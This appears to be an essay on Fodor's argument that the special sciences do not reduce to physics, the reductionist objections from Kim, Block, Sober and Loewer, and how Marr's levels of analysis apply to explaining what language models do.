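# Fodor's Autonomy of the Special Sciences and the Higher-Level Study of Neural Networks

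## Fodor's argument that special sciences do not reduce to physics

Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) was an American philosopher of mind who taught at MIT and later at Rutgers. In a 1974 paper, he argued that the special sciences need not reduce to physics even if everything they describe is physical. The special sciences are all the sciences other than basic physics, including psychology, economics and geology. His argument now bears on how to explain what a language model does. A language model is a neural network, and its weights, the numbers set during training, determine how it turns inputs into outputs. When the model answers a question, it only does arithmetic on those numbers. Fodor's argument bears on whether a proper explanation of the answer must therefore be in terms of weights. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, use the name "Redescription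 Fallacy" for a related inference, in which a critic notes that a system only does linear algebra or next-token prediction and concludes that it could not be a good model of some human cognitive capacity. They reason there much as Fodor did, without citing him. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, cites the 1974 paper and offers an "analogical extension" of it to the requirements for general intelligence.

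### The unity of science and the octopus

Fodor attacked the doctrine of the unity of science. Oppenheim and Putnam (1958), in *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis*, sorted the objects of science into six levels: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups. Anything above the bottom level can be broken down into parts that belong to the next level down. They proposed that a theory of the parts can eventually explain what the theory of the wholes explains, a step they called micro-reduction. These steps accumulate, so if neurons explain psychological laws, biochemistry explains neurons, and atomic physics explains molecules, nobody has to derive a person's behaviour directly from particle physics.

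Oppenheim and Putnam offered this as an empirical hypothesis and listed successes in its favour, including the structure of DNA and the networks of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. The all-or-none model neurons in these networks could carry out logical operations, and Oppenheim and Putnam took them as a starting point for hypothetical micro-reductions of memory and exact thinking. From economics they cited Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good, as a regularity that economists already derived from the preferences and choices of individuals. Fodor later used the same law as his main example of something that does not reduce to physics. His subtitle, "The Disunity of Science as a Working Hypothesis", reverses their title, though his bibliography does not list their paper.

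One of the two, Putnam, had by then supplied Fodor with his best material. In *The Nature of Mental States*, Putnam (1967) argued that pain is not a brain state. A brain-state theorist must find a physical-chemical state that the brains of a mammal, a reptile and an octopus can all be in, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. Any extraterrestrial that feels pain would have to share it too. Putnam admitted that evolution might have produced such a state in different species, since the eyes of octopuses and mammals have nearly the same structure although they developed from different kinds of cells. But the theory requires a shared physical state for every psychological state, so it fails if even one, such as hunger, has different physical correlates in the two animals.

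Putnam proposed instead that pain is a functional state, defined by its relations to sensory inputs, motor outputs and other states, whatever the organism is made of. He modelled the organism as a probabilistic automaton, an abstract machine with a table that gives the probability of every next state and output for each combination of state and input. Very different bodies can fit the same table. Philosophers call this multiple realization, meaning that one higher-level kind occurs in systems whose lower-level make-up differs in kind. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives memory as a possible case, since it depends on the hippocampus in humans and on quite different structures, called mushroom bodies, in bees.

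A brain-state theorist could respond by declaring "the mammal state or the octopus state" a single physical state. Putnam called this ad hoc and said it did not have to be taken seriously, but he gave no argument for dismissing it. Fodor spends much of his paper providing one.

### What reduction requires

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, first pins down what "reduce" means. Take a law of some special science:

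(1) S₁x → S₂x

This reads roughly as "all S₁ situations bring about S₂ situations". To reduce it to physics takes three further statements, and all three must be laws:

(2a) S₁x ⇄ P₁x

(2b) S₂x ⇄ P₂x

(3) P₁x → P₂x

P₁ and P₂ are predicates of physics, and (3) is a physical law. The statements under (2) are bridge laws. A bridge law states that a kind in one science is coextensive with a kind in a more basic one, meaning that exactly the same things fall under both. Given the bridge laws, (1) follows from (3) because an S₁ event is a P₁ event, P₁ events bring about P₂ events, and a P₂ event is an S₂ event. A whole science reduces to physics when every one of its laws does. The logic is the same if the reduction goes through neurology and biochemistry.

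This requirement is stronger than Oppenheim and Putnam's. Under their definition, the reducing theory must explain every observation that the reduced theory explains and be at least as well systematized. Matching predicates one to one is only a special case. Fodor concedes in a note that the reductionism he attacks is stronger than the version many philosophers of science hold. He suspects that the milder versions have the same defect but does not try to prove it.

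Fodor thinks people accept reductionism because they confuse it with a weaker doctrine, token physicalism, the view that every event the sciences describe is a physical event. (A token is a single occurrence; a type is what many occurrences have in common.) Type physicalism is the stronger view that every property named in a scientific law is a physical property. Suppose that someone pays a bill by signing a cheque. The payment is a physical event, in which a hand moves ink across paper. It does not follow that being a payment is the same property as being a movement of ink, and plenty of payments involve no ink. Every payment in history could be a physical event without there being any physical property that makes them payments.

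Reduction therefore requires token physicalism, and it also requires that every natural kind in a finished special science match a natural kind in a finished physics. A natural kind here is a class of things or events that figures in the laws of some science. Many true descriptions do not pick out natural kinds. Fodor's example is being transported to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, which is true of many events but appears in no law. He admits that his account is circular, since he explains kinds by laws and would have to explain laws by kinds, and that he does not know how to avoid this.

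Despite this circularity, P₁ has to be a natural kind of physics, because (3) is a law. A bridge law is also a law, so it has to connect one natural kind to another. A list of all the physical events that happen to be S₁ events would not be a bridge law, even though it would pick out the right events.

### Wampum, dollar bills and cheques

According to Gresham's law, when two kinds of money have the same face value but different intrinsic value, people hoard the kind with the higher intrinsic value, and it drops out of circulation. Loewer (2009), in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*, gives the example of Germans hoarding gold in the 1920s, when large quantities of paper money entered the economy.

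Fodor grants that every monetary exchange has a true description in physics and obeys physical laws. But the exchanges differ physically. Some involve wampum (shell beads), some involve dollar bills, and some involve signing a cheque. A physical description that covered them all would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of alternatives joined by "or". The chance that such a list picks out a physical kind is negligible, and if money did turn out to correspond to one, it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale".

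A physical predicate that happened to be true of every actual monetary exchange would still not provide a bridge law, because a law must also cover exchanges that could take place but never do. Fodor imagines an immortal "econophysicist" who writes down such a predicate after the last exchange has taken place. The econophysicist could find it only by brute enumeration. It would give no guidance about a currency that nobody invented, although Gresham's law, if true, would apply to that currency too.

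Economists can state and test a generalization about money without settling whether its instances resemble one another physically, a question Fodor calls "entirely irrelevant" to the generalization's truth or degree of confirmation. He thought psychology was in the same position. In 1974 there were firm data for only the roughest matches between types of psychological state and types of neurological state, and the nervous system might well achieve the same psychological end by many neurological means.

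Fodor also thought it increasingly likely that the laws of nature allow automata that satisfy psychological predicates but no neurological ones. If one such automaton is possible, then very many are, because, as Putnam had stressed, equivalent automata can be built from practically anything. The old formulation of the unity of science was thus "at the mercy of progress in the field of computer simulation", and Fodor remarks that nobody had meant it to be refuted by Newell, Shaw and Simon, who wrote some of the first artificial intelligence programs. This step requires only that such machines be possible, and leaves open whether any actual machine satisfies a given psychological predicate.

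### Why a disjunction of laws is not a law

Fodor has no quarrel with long disjunctions as such. He is happy to replace the bridge laws with weaker bridge statements:

(4) Sx ⇄ P₁x ∨ P₂x ∨ … ∨ Pₙx

If these are read as identities between events, they are enough for token physicalism. But the reductionist can still argue for reduction. Suppose that S₁ → S₂ has no exceptions. Then each physical state that realizes S₁ (P₁, P₂ and so on) leads, by some physical law, to one of the states that realize S₂ (call these P*). Together, these physical laws entail that P₁ or P₂ or any of the rest brings about one of the P* states. The reductionist concludes that this statement is also a law, since it follows logically from laws, and that the special science therefore reduces to physics.

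Fodor answers with an example. It is a law that sunlight falling on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and it is a law that friction causes heat. But he does not think it is a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrate synthesis or heat. The combined statement is true, but a statement built from two laws need not be a law itself. Loewer connects this point to evidence. On Fodor's view, observed instances confirm a generalization only if its predicates name natural kinds. Sticks that warm when rubbed together are instances of the combined statement, but observing them provides no evidence about what sunlight does to plants.

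The example shows that lawhood can be lost when laws are joined by "or", but it is less clear that this settles the case of (4). "Sunlight on plants or friction" corresponds to no kind in any science, whereas the disjunction in (4) covers exactly the events that some special science treats as a kind. Fodor says that it is "not strictly mandatory" to agree with him, but that anyone who disagrees can no longer identify the natural kinds of a science with the predicates in its laws, and he knew of no other account of kinds. Jaegwon Kim later challenged Fodor's treatment of the disjunction, arguing that if it cannot be confirmed by its instances, neither can the psychological kind that covers the same events.

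### Exceptions

The weaker schema also avoids a problem that the classical model faces. Fodor assumes that the laws of basic physics have no exceptions, while those of psychology and economics are widely known to have them. If (1) follows from (2) and (3), it can fail only where the physical law or the bridge law fails. If the physical law fails, physics has exceptions. If the bridge law fails, some S₁ event is not identical with a P₁ event, and the reductionist loses the physicalism that the reduction was meant to secure.

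If (4) replaces (2), a law of a special science can have exceptions even though every law of physics holds. The many physical states that can realize S₁ may include one, P′, which no physical law connects to any state that realizes S₂. When P′ realizes S₁, S₂ does not follow. For example, a shopkeeper who intends to keep back the silver coins might faint at the till, which physiology can explain but economics cannot.

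Economists could remove such exceptions by defining a separate kind of monetary system for each physical form that money takes. Their laws would then have no exceptions, but none would cover money in general. Fodor thinks scientists rightly keep the broad kinds instead, accept the exceptions, and expect a lower-level science to explain them.

### Why there are special sciences, and in what sense they are autonomous

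Fodor holds that there are special sciences because of "the way the world is put together", whereas a reductionist has to say that psychology exists because of human limitations. On the reductionist view, people do psychology because neurons are small and brains are inside skulls, and they would do neurology instead if, in Fodor's phrase, "brains were on the outside". A neural network whose weights are open to inspection comes close to this imagined case. Fodor replies that if the functional organization of the nervous system cuts across its neurological organization, a perfect view of the neurons would not make psychology redundant, because neurology lacks the kinds that psychology needs.

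Fodor does not claim to have proved that some natural kinds correspond to no physical kind. His reasons are not meant to be "knock-down" ones, since he considers this "finally an empirical question". The paper's last sentence makes two claims. The first, that physicalism does not *require* the special sciences to reduce to physics, is a point of logic and needs no data. The second, that they *probably do not* reduce, is a prediction about how the sciences will turn out. Applied to the opening question, the first claim blocks the step from "it is all arithmetic on weights" to "the explanation must be in weights". Only research can show whether a particular psychological description picks out a real kind in language models.

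The word "autonomy" covers at least two claims. Ontological autonomy means that the kinds of a higher-level science are not identical with kinds of a lower-level one. Methodological autonomy means that people can pursue the higher-level science without evidence from the lower level. One can accept the first claim, or something near it, and reject the second. Weiskopf argues in *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology* that a psychological model can explain behaviour completely without any mapping onto neurons, but that brain imaging and lesion studies may still count as evidence for or against it. Feest, in *The Continuing Relevance of 19th-Century Philosophy of Psychology*, likewise separates the standing of psychological explanations from the conduct of research. She denies that psychological research can proceed independently of neuroscience, since psychologists and neuroscientists correct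 one another's categories.

Fodor argued in 1974 that the special sciences are ontologically autonomous. Crane, in *The Autonomy of Psychology*, cites the paper for a "layered world" in which multiple realization keeps higher-level properties distinct from physical ones. Loewer reads the paper as making the stronger claim that even the facts about which special-science kinds and laws exist do not hold in virtue of physics, a view he finds "immensely implausible". One can accept that money is not a physical kind without accepting this stronger claim.

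The paper gives much less support to methodological autonomy. Fodor remarks that special scientists, when they assess a theory, seldom worry whether it will turn out to be physics in the long run. He treats this as a fact about scientific institutions that needs explaining, and his explanation is ontological. As Polger and Shapiro describe the resulting view in *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, there are separate and autonomous forms of inquiry because there are separate and irreducible kinds of things. Even if the kinds are separate, though, lower-level findings can still serve as evidence. Fodor claimed that a generalization is no less well confirmed if its instances have nothing physical in common, and physical findings could still bear on it in other ways. He also wrote that the main point of reduction is to explain the physical mechanisms by which events conform to the laws of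 the special sciences, and that neurologists might discover why quite different neural events have the same effects on behaviour. A psychologist who accepted the whole paper would still need physiology to find out why a generalization had failed on a particular occasion.

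## Reductionist objections and the replies to them

In 1992 Jaegwon Kim described Fodor's conclusion as "virtually uncontested" among philosophers of mind. The best-known objections since then have come from other physicalists. Several of them also accept multiple realization but deny that it implies autonomy, or the form of autonomy Fodor wanted.

### Jade and pain

In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Kim (1992) grants that different kinds of brain may realize pain. He argues that if they do, psychology is not an autonomous science, because it is not a single science.

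Kim's analogy is jade. People once thought jade was one mineral, but it is two, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. If the records showed that all the millions of green samples were jadeite, we would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none that nephrite is, even though every sample was an instance of "jade is green". The generalization is not projectible, meaning that its observed instances give no reason to expect the next one to fit. Kim treats projectibility as a mark of laws, so he concludes that "jade is green" is just two laws joined together.

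Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, gives a medical version. He imagines 50,000 recorded cases in which ibuprofen helped people with arthritis. Each of these people also counts as having "arthritis or lupus". If that predicate were projectible, the records would support giving ibuprofen for lupus, although they contain no information about lupus. Not every disjunction causes this problem. All emeralds are either African or non-African, but the two groups are similar enough for evidence about one to count for the other.

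Suppose that one neural state realizes pain in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians, and that psychologists have confirmed that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety in humans. Kim thinks we should not expect the same of Martians, because the regularity depends on how human brains are wired and Martian brains are wired differently. Fodor had said that the disjunction of physical states was unfit for laws. But by the laws of nature, a creature is in pain exactly when it is in one of those states, so pain seems equally unfit. Block restates this as a dilemma. If pain and the disjunction are both kinds, a bridge law can connect them and psychology reduces after all. If neither is a kind, there is no general science of pain.

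Kim's second argument starts from the premise that sciences group things by their causal powers. A particular pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realizes it. Otherwise, the higher level would have new powers that physics could not account for. So if the realizing states differ in their causal powers, the pains do too and do not belong in one scientific kind.

He proposes local reduction instead. For each type of system S, there can be a restricted bridge law, S → (M ↔ P), under which anything that belongs to S is in mental state M exactly when it is in physical state P. A psychology that was true of humans, reptiles and Martians would then have three separate reductions, one for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives temperature as a precedent, since it is a textbook case of reduction even though it differs physically from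 one kind of system to another. In a gas, temperature is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules. It is something else in a solid and something else in a plasma, and even a vacuum can have a temperature.

Kim concedes that a species may be too broad a type, since brains differ between people and change with age and injury. If brains differed enough, nobody would find it worthwhile to study the neural basis of human psychology in general, but each person's psychology would still reduce to that person's neurobiology. By the same reasoning, there could be a theory of one language model, or of a family of similarly built models, even if no psychology covered both models and humans.

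Fodor replied in 1997, in *Special Sciences: Still Autonomous after All These Years*, arguing that jade and pain are different. To be jade just is to be jadeite or nephrite, so the list is closed. Pain is a functional state, and the list of things that could realize it is open, because anything that played the right role would count. Kim had already considered this reply. He thought an open-ended list made no metaphysical difference, and that "having some property that plays the role of pain" is the same property as "having this one or that one or the next". Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, objects that appealing to open-endedness changes the argument, which then no longer rests on multiple realization alone.

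Fodor also argued, as Loewer reports, that evidence can support a claim about pain without supporting the equivalent claim about the disjunction, because confirmation depends on predicates and not just on the things they apply to. That seems right for someone who does not know that the two claims are equivalent. But Sober points out that any probabilistic account of confirmation that uses knowledge of the equivalence will treat them alike.

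A better reply starts from the problem with the jade evidence, which was that every sample was jadeite. If half had been nephrite, the evidence would have covered both minerals. If a generalization had held across ten unlike minerals, we might reasonably start to expect it of an eleventh. Similarly, a regularity that psychologists have seen only in humans is poor evidence about Martians, but one they had found in humans, octopuses and bees would be much better evidence.

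Pains also share a pattern of causes and effects by definition, if functionalism is right. Kim seems to regard this resemblance as superficial, like that between drugs that have nothing in common except that they cause sleep. Block thinks pains have more in common than that, and appeals to what he calls the "Disney principle". In cartoons teacups can think, but in the real world physical law limits what can fill a given functional role, so the things that can fill it are likely to share more than the role itself. How much more they share is an empirical matter and will vary from one psychological kind to another. Akand (2015) rejects the principle as an answer to Kim.

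Fodor could not explain why such regularities exist. In passages that Loewer quotes, he marvels that enormously complicated movements of particles "manage somehow to converge on stable macro-level properties", and he admits that he doesn't "even know how to think about why" there is anything except physics.

### Is the more general explanation better?

Kim agreed with Fodor that wildly mixed disjunctions do not belong in laws, but Sober is not convinced. His example is the law that water at a certain pressure boils above 100°C, which amounts to saying that it boils at 101°C, at 102°C and so on. Fodor accepts a disjunction in a bridge law only if it also occurs in laws at its own level, a condition that Block finds already hinted at in the 1974 paper. "Above 100°C" presumably meets this condition. Block thinks that the condition "has no teeth". If a psychological law holds, then the corresponding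 statement about the disjunctions is also physically necessary, and the dispute is about whether to call that statement a law.

Fodor warned in 1974 that accepting disjunctive laws would mean giving up his account of natural kinds. Sober compares this argument to Pascal's wager because it shows that giving up a belief would have bad consequences, not that the belief is true. Even if the disjunctive statement is not a law, he sees no reason why deriving the psychological law from it could not be explanatory.

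Sober also criticizes an argument about explanation that Putnam made in 1975. In Putnam's example, a cubical peg, 15/16 of an inch on each side, goes through a one-inch square hole but not through a round hole one inch across. Putnam thought the shapes and sizes explain this, and that a description of every particle in the peg and the board would be a terrible explanation or none at all, because it would not generalize. Sober replies that "there is a difference between explaining too much and not explaining at all". The particles play a causal role, unlike the peg's colour, which explains nothing. Science aims at depth as well as generality, and he thinks choosing between them is a matter of taste.

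Sometimes the detail also changes the numbers. Suppose that cigarette smoke always contains one of two carcinogens, A₁ or A₂. Let P be smoking and Q lung cancer. Then:

Pr(Q | P) = Pr(Q | A₁) Pr(A₁ | P) + Pr(Q | A₂) Pr(A₂ | P)

Suppose, for illustration, that the first carcinogen gives a smoker a 30% chance of cancer, the second gives 10%, and half of smokers inhale the first while the other half inhale the second. The chance of cancer given smoking is then 20%. This average doesn't match the risk of any smoker whose carcinogen we know, and it would change if manufacturers changed the mix. An oncologist who studied only whether smoking causes cancer, and not the individual carcinogens, would miss something important.

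An anti-reductionist can answer that explaining every instance of a pattern may still leave the pattern unexplained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, in which a pedestrian sees a car accident, runs to a phone booth and dials 9 and then 1. We can predict the next digit will be another 1 because we know what the pedestrian saw, knows and intends. People can learn the emergency number, notice an accident and press a button in countless physiological ways, and an account of one such sequence would not show what they all have in common. Sober thinks this changes the question from what physics can explain to what it can describe.

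That response works less well for a case Loewer takes from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. In the early eighteenth century, John Arbuthnot found that more boys than girls had been born in London in each of 82 years. One could in principle trace the physiology behind every birth and add up the totals, but the result would still look like a gigantic coincidence. It no longer looks like one given R. A. Fisher's explanation in terms of natural selection. Loewer grants that Kitcher has a point, but does not think the case requires extra laws, since the regularity already follows from physical facts and laws.

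Sober seems right that we can choose whether to ask about one birth or about all 82 years. But once we ask about all 82 years, whether a list of births answers the question is not a matter of taste.

Sober, too, wants to keep psychology. Psychological and physical explanations of the same behaviour are usually compatible, so we don't have to give up a well-supported psychological explanation when we find a physical one.

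### How common is multiple realization?

All this assumes that multiple realization is widespread. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale (1999), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, argued that it looks widespread because philosophers compare mental states and brain states at different grains. They describe mental states coarsely enough that a hungry human and a hungry octopus are in the same state, but brain states so finely that almost any difference in tissue makes for a different state. If both were described coarsely, the two animals might share a brain state as well. They might not share even the mental state if both were described finely, since a hungry octopus behaves very differently from a hungry human.

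Neuroscientists' practice supports this to some extent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kim and John Bickle both argue that studying macaque vision to understand human vision would make little sense if the two species realized vision in radically different ways. Such research has worked well.

But macaques are close relatives of ours, so this success is little evidence about systems that share no ancestry with us. Bechtel and Mundale also observe that neuroscientists classify brain structures partly by function. If two areas count as the same partly because they do the same job, the match between brain kinds and psychological kinds is less surprising and gives less support to reduction.

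Anti-reductionists can also look for multiple realization within a single brain. After an injury, people sometimes recover an ability using different neural structures. Kim and Bickle reply that such recovery follows a regular course and often leaves people worse at the task, so it is unclear whether they have regained the same psychological function.

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro's *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016) proposes a test for which physical differences count as multiple realization. A steel corkscrew and an otherwise identical aluminium one are not two realizations of a corkscrew in any interesting sense, because the metal makes no difference to how they pull a cork. A corkscrew with a single lever and one with a rack and pinion are better candidates, since they pull it in different ways. To count as multiple realizations, two things must belong to the same kind in the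 higher-level science and to different kinds in the lower-level one. The features that distinguish them at the lower level must be among those that make them members of the higher-level kind. The difference between them must also go beyond the variation that the higher-level science already recognizes within that kind.

Polger and Shapiro find that natural cases of multiple realization are relatively uncommon by this standard. Fodor's own example of wampum and dollar bills does not clearly meet it, since the difference between shell and paper may be more like that between steel and aluminium.

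However, if a physical difference fails the test because it does not matter to the job, the higher-level science can safely ignore it. A shortage of multiple realization would therefore damage Fodor's explanation of why there are special sciences without showing that scientists need the lower-level details. Polger and Shapiro do not conclude that scientists need those details either. They think a science is justified if it finds causes that make a difference to outcomes, whether or not its kinds reduce, and that there may be more kinds of explanation than kinds of things.

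### Explaining autonomy from below

Loewer distinguishes two positions that Fodor's readers tend to conflate. On the weaker one, special sciences have their own concepts and their own ways of confirming hypotheses, but physics determines which regularities are lawful. A biologist can have good evidence for Mendel's laws without any idea of how physics implements them. The stronger, metaphysical position, which Loewer finds in Fodor's paper, is that the special sciences have basic laws of their own.

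Loewer's argument against the metaphysical position uses two imaginary worlds with the same physical facts and physical laws. Gresham's law is a basic law only in the first, but bad money drives out good in both because all the particles move in the same way. In both worlds, it is also true that people would not have hoarded gold if the government had not issued so much paper money. Economists in the two worlds would collect the same evidence and make the same predictions. According to Loewer, the extra law could make a difference only to what would have happened if physics itself had been different, and no experiment could test that.

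The lighter position still leaves open Fodor's puzzle about why stable regularities exist at all. Franklin (2022), in *Explaining the Autonomy of the Special Sciences*, thinks that lower-level science can solve it case by case. His example is the nerve signal, which does not depend on exactly how individual ions move across a neuron's membrane. The membrane's gated ion channels open and close in response to conditions such as voltage, so many different patterns of ionic motion produce the same signal. This is a reductive explanation of why the signal is autonomous.

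Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?*, gives a general definition, and makes autonomy a matter of degree. Let B and A be higher-level facts, such as the temperature of the water in a kettle and its boiling. Let b be the lower-level fact that underlies B, here the exact motion of the molecules. A is autonomous from b, given B, if two conditions hold:

- P(A | b) > P(A): taken by itself, the lower-level fact is relevant.
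- P(A | B & b) ≈ P(A | B): once we know the higher-level fact, the lower-level one adds almost nothing.

Whether a kettle boils depends heavily on how the water's molecules move. But given that the water is at 100°C under normal conditions, it makes no further difference which molecule is moving in which direction. Robertson insists that this irrelevance is a feature of the world, not of our limited minds.

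The "almost" allows for exceptions. In the Game of Life, a simple computer simulation on a grid of cells, patterns called gliders travel diagonally at a fixed speed, and we can predict where one will be without tracking every cell. This works until debris hits the glider, and only the detailed state of the grid determines when that happens. Autonomy can also vary within one science. Evolutionary biology can explain without quantum mechanics why European robins migrate, but Robertson holds that explaining how they navigate requires it.

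Her second condition is close to one that Sober expects to fail. He doubts that different realizations of a property will usually confer the same probability on its effects. In the smoking example they do not, since learning which carcinogen a smoker inhaled changes the chance of cancer. Smoking and the kettle both involve multiple realization, but smoking is a case of weak autonomy and the kettle a case of strong autonomy, because only in smoking do the differences between the realizers affect the outcome.

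In *Distributional Counterfactual Dependence in the Special Sciences*, Zhang (2026) proposes a different criterion, on which a higher-level explanation is redundant only if a lower-level one can replace it without loss. The replacement must rest on evidence independent of the results it is meant to explain. It must also account for the same contrast, in the same features of the outcome, over the same range of conditions and at the same level of detail.

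Zhang illustrates this with an invented experiment in which people make more slow errors when they do a second task at the same time. In one neural model, a signal either gets through, which produces a fast correct response, or fails, which produces a slow guess that is right half the time. For easy stimuli, the second task lowers the chance of transmission from 0.8 to 0.6, so the probability of a slow error rises from 0.1 to 0.2. For hard stimuli, the chance of transmission falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and the probability of a slow error rises from 0.2 to 0.3. If there is independent evidence for these transmission probabilities and for the rule that links transmission to responses, the neural model can replace the psychological explanation.

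A second model has the same overall error rate and the same proportion of fast responses in every condition, but all of its errors are fast. It would pass a check on either statistic but still fail to explain the slow errors, because it produces none.

This test is demanding, but a reductionist can pass it, so it is fairer than an argument that rules out reduction in advance. The result depends on the question asked, as Sober would expect. The second model could still be used to answer a question about overall error rates.

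### Which readings of autonomy survive

Loewer's argument seems to refute the idea that special sciences have basic laws in addition to those of physics. Ontological autonomy in the narrower sense, which concerns only kinds, is harder to judge. It may well hold for money, but in general it depends on whether a long disjunction can be a kind, and neither Fodor nor Kim gives a decisive reason for his answer. The answer appears to affect little research.

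Explanatory autonomy is easier to defend. A higher-level explanation can be good, and the right answer to a question, even though everything it describes is physical and even if its kinds reduce to lower-level ones. Robertson and Zhang each give a condition that a particular explanation can meet or fail, and neither condition requires multiple realization.

The replies give the least support to methodological autonomy. Psychologists can work without a theory of quantum gravity, but it doesn't follow that they can ignore neurons. Whether they can may differ from one psychological generalization to the next, and to find out, they would have to compare systems that differ at the lower level or study that level directly.

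## Marr's levels applied to neural networks

Researchers who study language models often take their idea of levels from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, rather than from Fodor. Both schemes run from the abstract to the physical. But they address different questions, and placing a finding on one of Marr's levels does not settle whether that level is autonomous in any of Fodor's senses.

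### Three questions about a cash register

Marr (1982) introduced his levels in *Vision* with the example of a supermarket cash register. The first level, which he calls the computational theory, covers what the register does and why. The register adds prices, and Marr explains why it doesn't multiply them. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not affect the total, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. According to Marr, these conditions define addition.

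The second level is the representation and algorithm the register uses. A register might hold prices as Arabic numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry when the sum exceeds nine. With a different representation it might need a different algorithm, and some representations make a job much harder, as Roman numerals do for multiplication. The third level is the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register's transistors. Marr also mentions a computer made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that ran a standard algorithm for never losing at tic-tac-toe.

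Marr accepts something like multiple realization at two points, since many algorithms can compute one function and many devices can run one algorithm. But he does not use Fodor's argument here. His levels are three questions about one system, whereas Fodor compares the kinds and laws of different sciences, such as economics and physics. Marr's top level need not belong to psychology. For example, he uses the mathematics of filtering to explain why certain cells in the retina respond to circular patches of light, so his question is computational even though it is about single neurons.

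Marr's three questions do not imply that their answers are irreducible. Suppose that every possible adding machine used the same algorithm and the same kind of chip. We could still ask what the machines compute, how, and in what material, even though bridge laws would connect all three answers. A claim about how the levels depend on one another is therefore an addition to Marr's framework. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) adds such claims in a framework for assessing whether AI systems are conscious. It expands Marr's three levels to five and brings in multiple realizability, along with supervenience, the principle that two systems cannot differ at a higher level without also differing at a lower one.

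Marr thought the levels are "coupled, but only loosely". The hardware influences the choice of algorithm. For example, connections are easy to add in a brain because nerve fibres grow in three dimensions, and this favours algorithms that do many things at once. Some phenomena need explaining at only one or two levels. Afterimages come mainly from the physical mechanism of the eye, but explaining the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, requires mentioning that the drawing has two reasonable interpretations.

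Marr thought the computational level mattered most, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. But he also called this level "a necessary complement" to the others, and held that understanding a device completely requires understanding it at all three. His view gives researchers a reason to start at the computational level and then study the other two. His own research moved between levels. Experiments on human perception convinced him and Tomaso Poggio that their first algorithm for depth vision was not the one the brain uses, but they kept the computational theory behind it.

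### Where the weights belong

It is obvious which part of a cash register is the hardware, but not which part of a neural network is, and psychologists were arguing about this long before language models existed. James McClelland and David Rumelhart had proposed a model in which a memory is a pattern spread over many simple connected units. Donald Broadbent replied in *A question of levels* (1985). According to McClelland and Rumelhart, he conceded that memory is probably distributed in this way, but thought this was a fact about implementation, whereas psychology properly concerns the computational level.

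In *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent*, Rumelhart and McClelland (1985) objected that Broadbent had left out the middle level. Their model described how people store and retrieve information, so it was an algorithm and competed directly with other psychological theories of memory. They did not cite Fodor, but they answered an argument that a follower of his might make, that a network is like assembly code (instructions close to the machine's own) and psychology is like a program in a more readable language such as Pascal. They replied that the two match exactly if a compiler translated the program from Pascal, but a program written directly in assembly code may match no Pascal program. They expected higher-level theories of memory to be useful approximations that break down in places, as Newtonian mechanics does.

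This seems to apply even more to language models, because training sets the weights directly and no compiler guarantees that they correspond to a tidy program stated in terms of beliefs or rules. Such a program may still exist, but someone has to show that it does.

Researchers still disagree about where a neural network belongs among Marr's levels. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, treat the network like a brain and place its artificial neurons and circuits at the implementation level, where researchers study them with tools modelled on neuroscience. They would infer the algorithm from behaviour, such as systematic errors and judgements of similarity, as cognitive psychologists do with people. On this placement, "higher-level" means anything above neurons and circuits, and most of mechanistic interpretability is low-level work.

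Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, also describe mechanistic interpretability as looking into a "neural substrate", but they regard it and prompting as complementary and think that well-designed prompts can uncover internal structure too. If so, researchers can use both methods to study the algorithmic level. "Higher-level" then describes what a researcher finds out, so a prompting experiment is no higher-level than a circuit experiment if both identify the same algorithm.

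A stricter reading puts only the hardware at Marr's bottom level. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, identify the substrate with computer hardware and the algorithm with the matrix multiplications that turn input into output. The weights are the numbers in those multiplications, so they belong to the algorithm. This reading is closer to Marr, who described his bottom level as "the detailed computer architecture". It makes a circuit in a language model a higher-level object.

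The same weights can run on quite different chips, which is a clear case of multiple realization. On the strict reading, this shows only that we can ignore the chips. The independence of software from hardware does not imply that psychology is independent of weights, because the weights are software. A description in terms of weights and one in terms of goals or concepts both describe the same program. Keller and Eisenmann note that we can know every matrix multiplication and still not know the "cognitive procedure" behind a model's decisions, and Rumelhart and McClelland had already suggested that the algorithmic level contains many sublevels.

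### A prediction from the training task

Analysis at Marr's top level can produce findings about language models without examining their weights. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) started from the task that shapes these models, predicting the next word of Internet text. They reasoned that a system built for this task should favour probable text even when a question has one right answer and probability is irrelevant. The more uncertain the model is about what the input requires, the more its answer will depend on which outputs are common in general.

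They tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 correctly counted the letters in a list 97% of the time when there were 30 letters and 17% of the time when there were 29. The number "30" is much more common in writing than "29", though counting to it is no easier. In another test, GPT-4 had to decode messages in which each letter had been moved 13 places along the alphabet. It got 51% of them right when they were probable sentences and 13% when they were improbable ones.

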